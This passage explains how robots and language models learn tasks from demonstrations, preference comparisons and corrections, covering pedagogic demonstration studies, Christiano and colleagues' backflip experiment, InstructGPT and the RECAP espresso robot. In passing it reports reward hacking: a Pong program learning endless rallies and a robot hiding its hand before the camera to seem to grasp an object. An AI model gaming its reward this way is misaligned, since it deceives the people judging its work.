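The example is artificial, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards. A demonstrator that took the most rewarding path went straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. When the demonstrator instead chose its path to be informative, it also visited the second-best place, and the robot then performed significantly better. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative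 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues solved larger problems of this kind, and their solutions also included teaching. In both studies, however, a computer worked out how the simulated person should teach.

People adapt their demonstrations to help a learner, to some extent, without being told how. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026; first published in 2016) compare this to teaching someone what even numbers are. The examples 2, 2 and 2 are all correct, but 2, 18 and 202 are far more helpful because they rule out other ideas the learner might have.

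In one experiment, 58 people guided a figure across a grid to a goal, knowing that stepping on certain colours lost them points. Each person knew which colours these were. Some simply played, while others knew that someone would watch their path and then use what they had learned on a different grid. The second group went out of their way to walk on safe colours, sometimes going back and forth over them. They returned to a square 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 for the first group. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which treated every path as ordinary play, inferred the value of the colours more accurately from the second group's paths.

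Experts adjust even very practised movements when they teach. In *Expert pianists make specific exaggerations for teaching*, Tominaga, Knoblich and Sebanz (2022) asked pianists to play the same short piece as if performing for an audience and as if teaching students. When 31 of them taught staccato (short, separate notes), they left gaps of 134 milliseconds between notes, compared with 128 when performing. When they taught loud and soft playing, they changed between the two more abruptly. They did not exaggerate features unrelated to the lesson. The six-millisecond difference is tiny, and the study did not test whether it helped students learn.

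But people asked to teach do not always do so. In *Show or Tell?* (2020), most people who had to teach a game by demonstration simply played for the highest score. When they played less than perfectly, the researchers could find no clear teaching strategy behind it. Guidance did improve novices' demonstrations in *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025), including on tasks they had not been trained on.

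According to *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching*, someone demonstrating a task typically makes sure the learner is paying attention, and slows down or exaggerates the important parts. A factory worker who wears a camera without knowing what it is for has no reason to do any of this. Much of the data that engineers call demonstrations comes from people who, like this worker, were not demonstrating in the everyday sense.

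Engineers could ask people to teach, but teaching works better for programs that infer a goal than for programs that copy actions. A behavioural clone of the teachers in the grid experiment would walk back and forth over coloured tiles for no reason, and a clone of the pianists would play every staccato passage as if teaching a beginner.

A program that infers goals from behaviour can become overconfident if it wrongly assumes that people are teaching it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use the example of a robot that does not know whether it may walk on the grass and sees a woman take the pavement. If she is simply going somewhere and picks either surface at random when both are allowed, the probability that grass is allowed falls only from 1/2 to 1/3. If she is teaching, she would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so the robot can be certain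 that it is not. A robot that wrongly assumes she is teaching will therefore rule out the grass when there is still a 1/3 chance that it is allowed.

Milli and Dragan prove that wrongly assuming someone is teaching is at least as harmful as failing to notice that they are. They also reanalysed the data from Ho and colleagues' experiment. As expected, a program that assumed teaching did badly with people who were just playing. More surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, it did no better than the simpler program, which did not assume teaching. Milli and Dragan think this is because people differ in how much they teach, but letting the program estimate how much each person was teaching made no difference. On this evidence, it seems safer to keep the program's assumptions simple and help people become better teachers.

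### Choosing between two clips

No amount of teaching skill helps when the demonstrator cannot do the task. A person has no way to show a simulated one-legged robot how to do a backflip, because her joints and muscles do not correspond to the robot's. She can, however, tell a good attempt from a bad one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained the robot using this ability alone, in a repeating cycle:

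1. The robot tries things, at first at random.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. She can also call them equal or decline to compare them.
3. A neural network adjusts its estimate of the reward to fit all the choices so far.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the robot to raise this estimated reward.

After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, so they knew exactly what they were looking for. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that some of them also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. That function also produced a backflip, but a much less elegant one.

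To learn from the choices, the program needs a formula that connects them to rewards. Let r̂(A) be the total estimated reward of the moments in clip A. The probability that the person prefers clip A to clip B is then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r̂(A)) / (exp(r̂(A)) + exp(r̂(B))).

The probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the totals. If A is one point ahead, the person is expected to choose it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is three points ahead, 95 per cent. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives each one's chance of winning. Training adjusts r̂ to make the observed choices as probable as possible. This is close to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, except that the person chooses between two clips instead of among everything she could have done.

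People sometimes press the wrong button. If A were ten points ahead, the formula would give B about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen, so a single slip could badly distort the reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that one answer in ten is random, which gives the lower-scoring option at least a 5 per cent chance of being chosen, however obvious the comparison. A similar allowance would have helped with the driver who fails to notice one red light in a thousand.

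### Why recognising is easier

Someone performing the backflip would have to choose the right force for every joint many times a second. If she wrote a reward for it instead, she would have to find measurements that separate a backflip from everything else the robot might do, including things she has never imagined. Comparing two clips only requires her to consider two attempts the robot has made. She doesn't need to know what makes one better, just as people can recognise a friend's face without knowing which features they go by.

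Each choice contains very little information. OpenAI counts the 900 comparisons as 900 bits, about as much as a line or two of plain text. They were enough because the robot learned the movements through about 70 hours of simulated practice. The method therefore replaces the demonstration with a great deal of trial and error, which is much easier in a simulator than in a kitchen.

The judge also has to keep comparing behaviours throughout training, because the robot's behaviour changes as it learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the estimated reward covered only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies. This is a form of reward hacking, and in new comparisons the judge could mark such rallies as unwanted.

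Comparisons worked well for tasks with a known score, which the researchers hid from the program. In simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the hidden score. One robot learned better from people than from a simulated judge that always chose the clip with the higher score, apparently because the people had been asked to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. Results in video games were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the program could not finish the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

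A person who judges a robot from video can reward only what the video shows. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge. For some skills, video may never show enough to judge the robot's performance. Someone who can pick up a ceramic plate without breaking it may be unable to tell from a video whether a robot is pressing too hard, and would then be better at doing the task than at judging it.

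### Demonstrations first, then practice

Each way of conveying a task fails in its own way:

| Channel | What the person has to do | What it can carry | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | State what to do in each situation | Procedures and limits that she can put into words | She leaves out steps, or a situation arises that nobody foresaw |
| Reward | Write a formula for success | Measurable goals, even ones that nobody knows how to reach | The program scores highly without doing what she wanted |
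| Demonstration | Do the task and let a computer record it | Skills and customs that she cannot describe | The program copies her faults, misses cues outside the recording, or meets situations she never did |
| Comparison | Pick the better of two attempts | Standards that she can recognise but not state or meet | An attempt only looks good, or she cannot tell which is better |
| Correction | Take over, or give the right action, when the program goes wrong | Ways out of the mistakes that the program really makes | Her interventions are uneven and do little for fine points such as speed |

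Developers now often use several of these channels in turn, usually starting with demonstrations, because comparisons and corrections need a program that already does something worth judging. A robot that moves at random will never make an espresso, and a person choosing between two of its failed attempts gives it very little information.

In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT first on demonstrations and then on human rankings. People wrote sample answers to users' requests, and the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate them. People then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict these rankings. Reinforcement learning then trained the first model to give answers that the second predicted people would rank highly. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was far larger. Ranking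 let people teach the model standards they could apply as readers, even when they could not have written the best answer themselves.

Demonstrations can also supply comparisons without extra work. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a 2018 system by Borja Ibarz and colleagues that learned first from human demonstrations, then from preferences. It counted every demonstration as better than anything the program did. In 2024, Omar Shaikh and colleagues applied a similar idea to writing. Their method, DITTO, starts from a handful of texts by one person, such as emails, and treats each as better than whatever the language model writes for the same request. A few demonstrations can therefore produce many comparisons.

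The assumption that the expert's behaviour is the behaviour wanted becomes false when the program becomes better at the task than the expert, which can happen in a video game. The assumption is much safer for someone who wants emails written in her own style, since her own emails are the best evidence of that style.

Physical Intelligence, the company that developed the robot-control models π0 and π0.5, has combined demonstrations with corrections and trial and error. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe the method, which they call RECAP. The robot first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations of many tasks, then from demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso. After that it practises:

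1. The robot attempts the task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over when something goes wrong.
2. A second network learns to predict, from any moment in an attempt, how many steps remain until success.
3. The program uses these predictions to label each action as good or bad.
4. The policy learns from all the data, including the failures, with the labels attached. When the robot works, the program asks it for actions of the "good" kind.

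Suppose the second network predicts that 200 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts that 120 remain. The estimate has fallen by 80 in 50 steps, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of expectations and the action counts as good. If the robot had dropped the cup, the estimate would have risen sharply and the action would have counted as bad. A behavioural clone would have learned to imitate both the good action and the bad one.

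After practising, the robot completed more than twice as many espresso and varied laundry tasks per hour as the version that had learned from demonstrations, and failed about half as often. It already folded T-shirts and shorts successfully nearly every time, but two rounds of practice increased the number it folded per hour by 50 per cent. It assembled cardboard boxes more slowly after the first round, then at twice the original rate after the second. The final success rate was around 90 per cent or higher on every task except the varied laundry. These are the company's own measurements, and people had to judge the attempts and reset the scene between them.

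The corrections had a limited role. RECAP labels every correction as good, but Amin and colleagues acknowledge that taking over a moving robot is disruptive and that even experts do it unevenly. They found corrections useful for large mistakes and left details such as speed to the robot's own practice. The gains with T-shirts and shorts came without any corrections. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), working in rounds also lets developers test each new version on a real robot before going further.

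Practice can also remove a particular fault. In one test, the robot started with a T-shirt laid out so that the earlier version often folded it with the collar facing down. The researchers counted an attempt as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up within 200 seconds. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time. The researchers had to specify which way up the collar should be, but they didn't have to explain how to fold a shirt.
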